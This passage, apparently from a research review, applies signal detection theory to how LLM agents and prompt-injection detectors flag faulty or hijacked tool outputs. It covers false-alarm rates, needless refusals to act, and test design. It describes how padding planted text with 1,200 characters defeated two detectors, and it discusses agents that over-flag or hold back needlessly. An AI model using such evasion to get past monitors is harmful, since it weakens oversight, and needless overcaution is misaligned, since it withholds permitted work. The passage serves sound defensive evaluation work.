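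Published evaluations tend to include many faults, which hides how many false alerts a check would raise when faults are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of the detectors the team built, when given a random hijacked session and a random ordinary one, ranked the hijacked session as more suspicious 88% of the time. If attacks occurred in 2% of sessions, that detector would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

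The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text being checked. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors of planted commands on harmless text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and since most tasks involve several outputs, it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, and count them per task as well as per output.

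### Telling faults apart, or just complaining more

An agent can raise its hit rate by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this from a real ability to tell faulty inputs from sound ones. It assumes that each input produces some amount of suspicion and that the agent flags the input if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies along a bell curve for sound inputs and along another, further up the scale, for faulty ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′:

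d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For Kraishan's silent faults, d′ = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84. For faults with an error message, which agents flagged 91.3% of the time, it is 1.36 − (−0.62) = 1.98. Both calculations use the same false-alarm rate, so a general readiness to complain can't explain the gap.

Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ where it was. The middle two rows below are hypothetical:

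| Agent | Flags faulty returns | Flags sound returns | d′ | Flags that are right, if 1% of returns are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan's agents, silent faults | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.84 | 2.2% |
| A more suspicious agent | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 1.6% |
| A much less suspicious agent | 6.9% | 1% | 0.84 | 6.5% |
| Kraishan's agents, announced faults | 91.3% | 26.8% | 1.98 | 3.3% |

An agent with a d′ of 0.84 is a poor detector of rare faults at any threshold. If the threshold is strict enough that the agent flags only 1% of sound returns, it misses 93% of the faulty ones, and most of its flags are still wrong.

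The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the threshold. A higher value means the agent needs more suspicion before it flags anything. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why both numbers matter. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

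Comparing hit rates alone can rank the better model second. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should not act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, while the criterion moved towards acting, from 0.13 to 0.47. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 held back in about 66% of the cases where it should have, down from 71% for GPT-5.4, but needlessly in only about 9% of the others, down from 21%.

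Prompts can shift the criterion with little effect on sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether people or AI had written various texts, and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not nearly all the same, the criterion shifted reliably every time, but d′ shifted reliably in only three. A warning that tools may return wrong data could have the same effect, so a test of such a warning needs to include correct tool outputs too.

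The d′ values for Kraishan's agents are rough, because they pool six models that may have different thresholds, and the two bell curves may not be equally wide. In a small test, an agent may also flag every fault, which makes H 100% and d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, describes the usual correction, which is to add half a flag to the count and one to the number of inputs. A score of 20 out of 20 then becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

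### Ignoring a sound result

An agent that becomes too suspicious may reject good data. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a different value from the one the model was likely to give from memory, such as an unexpected share price. The model had to report the tool's value. In the other 250 tasks, the same tools were available, but the model should have answered without them.

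The main score is the share of the 750 tasks in which the model called the tool and used the result without adding invented details. The best score was 86.33%, for Grok-4.3:

| Model | Used the tool and its result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
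| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Most of the shortfall came from models that never called the tool, so 86.33% does not measure how often models trust a sound result. All but two of the 19 models ignored a result in fewer than 6% of the tasks. The two exceptions, both older Llama models, also called tools on most of the questions that needed none.

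These results suggest that most models readily accept surprising tool results, at least in short tasks with no warning about the tools. Agents may reject sound data more often once a developer adds such a warning or trains them to look for faults, and rerunning a test like this one would show whether they do. A model also scores better on this test if it accepts values that conflict with its memory, while a check based on the model's own knowledge looks for those conflicts. An agent could satisfy both by reporting the tool's figure and mentioning that it looks unusual.

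### When to interrupt the user

Whether a flag should lead to a question depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a fault given everything the agent has read, C the cost of asking the user, and L the loss if the agent acts on the fault. Asking costs C whether or not there is a fault. Carrying on costs L if there is one and nothing if there isn't, which averages pL. If asking always prevents the harm, the agent should ask when pL > C, or

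p > C / L.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the lawyer's time, worth £6. In one job, the agent summarises a lease for a colleague, and a wrong figure would take £60 of the lawyer's time to correct. In another job, the agent sends £48,000 in rent to an account whose details it has looked up, and the money would be lost if the details were wrong.

| Job | Cost of asking | Cost of acting on the fault | Ask if the chance of a fault exceeds |
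|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | £6 | £60 | 10% |
| Bank transfer | £6 | £48,000 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |

If 1% of returns are faulty, a return that an agent like Kraishan's flags has a 2.2% chance of being faulty, and one it doesn't flag has a 0.57% chance. The check therefore changes neither decision, because the agent should not ask about the summary even after a flag and should ask about the transfer even without one. The check would be worth having only for mistakes that cost between about £280 and £1,060, where a flag raises the probability of a fault above the threshold for asking.

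A weak check is more useful if it triggers something cheaper than a question. If a second lookup costs £1, the threshold for the summary falls to 1.7%, and a flag is enough to justify the lookup. This assumes that the second lookup does not return the same error. If the response prevents the harm only with probability r, the threshold rises to C/(rL). A lawyer who has dismissed 45 false alarms for every real one may stop reading alarms carefully, which lowers r.

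The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimates how likely each possible meaning of a request is, simulates the user's answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the tests involved vague requests, not faulty inputs, and the method relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that detects nothing wrong with a lease will estimate p too low and never ask.

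How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task on a computer. The agent might wait until the end of the job to ask about a doubtful summary, but it has to ask about a doubtful transfer before the money is sent.

### A test design

A good test starts with pairs of runs that differ only in whether one input is faulty. Tao and Yin did this in ToxicBench. RITE also has matched versions, but its results don't include a false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d′ from them. The runs with sound inputs matter because agents also mishandle good data. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), where agents use real tool servers, 19.8% of GPT-5.5's diagnosed failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's came from drawing the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned.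 Some of the sound inputs should look odd, such as a genuine rent increase of 40%, because otherwise an agent could score well by flagging anything unusual.

The test also needs proof that the fault reached the agent. In Tao and Yin's main test, a corrupted return reached the agent in only 74–86% of the runs meant to contain one, depending on the framework, so they measured agents' responses only in those runs. If they had used every run, an agent that flagged every fault it saw could have scored as low as 74%. Liu checks whether an attack reaches the tool output without running an agent. He replays a benchmark's correct tool calls once with clean data and once with an attack planted, and counts an output as altered only if the two versions differ. Searching for the attacker's words would miss some cases because AgentDojo splits long text across lines.

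Fault-free runs need repeating because an agent may get different results on the same task by chance. Kraishan repeated them, but Tao and Yin compared verification methods using only one fault-free and one corrupted run per task for each method. Using single runs did limited harm, because agents in their main test completed over 90% of the tasks in fault-free runs, but small differences between methods could still be due to chance.

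Flagging a fault, checking it, recovering from it and telling the user about it need separate scores. ToxicBench nearly does this, but it counts a flag only if it appears in the final answer, so it can't distinguish an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it from one that never noticed. Flags are also hard to score. In one audit of 240 runs, two people judged whether the agent had pointed out an anomaly. They agreed on 86% of the runs, but would have agreed on about 84% by chance (kappa = .09). A fixed field for reporting doubts in the agent's output would make scoring easier, though it might also prompt the agent to look for something to report.

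A check that learns from examples has to be tested on faults, tasks and tools that were absent from its training. One evaluation that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested a detector called Skynet on unseen types of anomaly. Panthi and Abdelfattah kept their test tasks separate from the tasks they took their rules from. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on new tools and a new benchmark. When they hid the names of all the tools from one detector, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. None of the detectors they trained on one set of agent logs did better than chance on logs from AgentDojo, although one was almost perfect when they trained it on AgentDojo itself. Liu found that PIGuard, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark called BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A likely reason is that its training data contained 1,116 complete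 BIPIA inputs.

A check meant to stop tampering needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how the check works. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only the test of a detector called Praetor did this. Liu used fixed attacks and describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds. Abbasi and colleagues also assumed an attacker who does not adapt, but they tried one simple trick, adding 1,200 characters to each planted text. This cut one detector's hit rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and another's from 68.2% to zero. They did not test whether the longer texts would still have hijacked an agent.

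The wrong documents in a test should resemble those that real searches return. Lee and colleagues used less realistic passages, which were either evidence for unrelated questions or fake snippets of two or three sentences written by a language model. *MUDDLE* (2026) does better by surrounding the right document with whole documents on similar subjects, and by testing these separately from random ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) comes closest to the Alder Court problem. For each question, its test aims to include 10 real web pages that are easy to confuse with the evidence, preferably differing in only one respect, such as the place or the person's role, and 20 outdated pages. A law firm could build a similar test from its own files, using leases for clients with similar names and earlier versions of the right lease.
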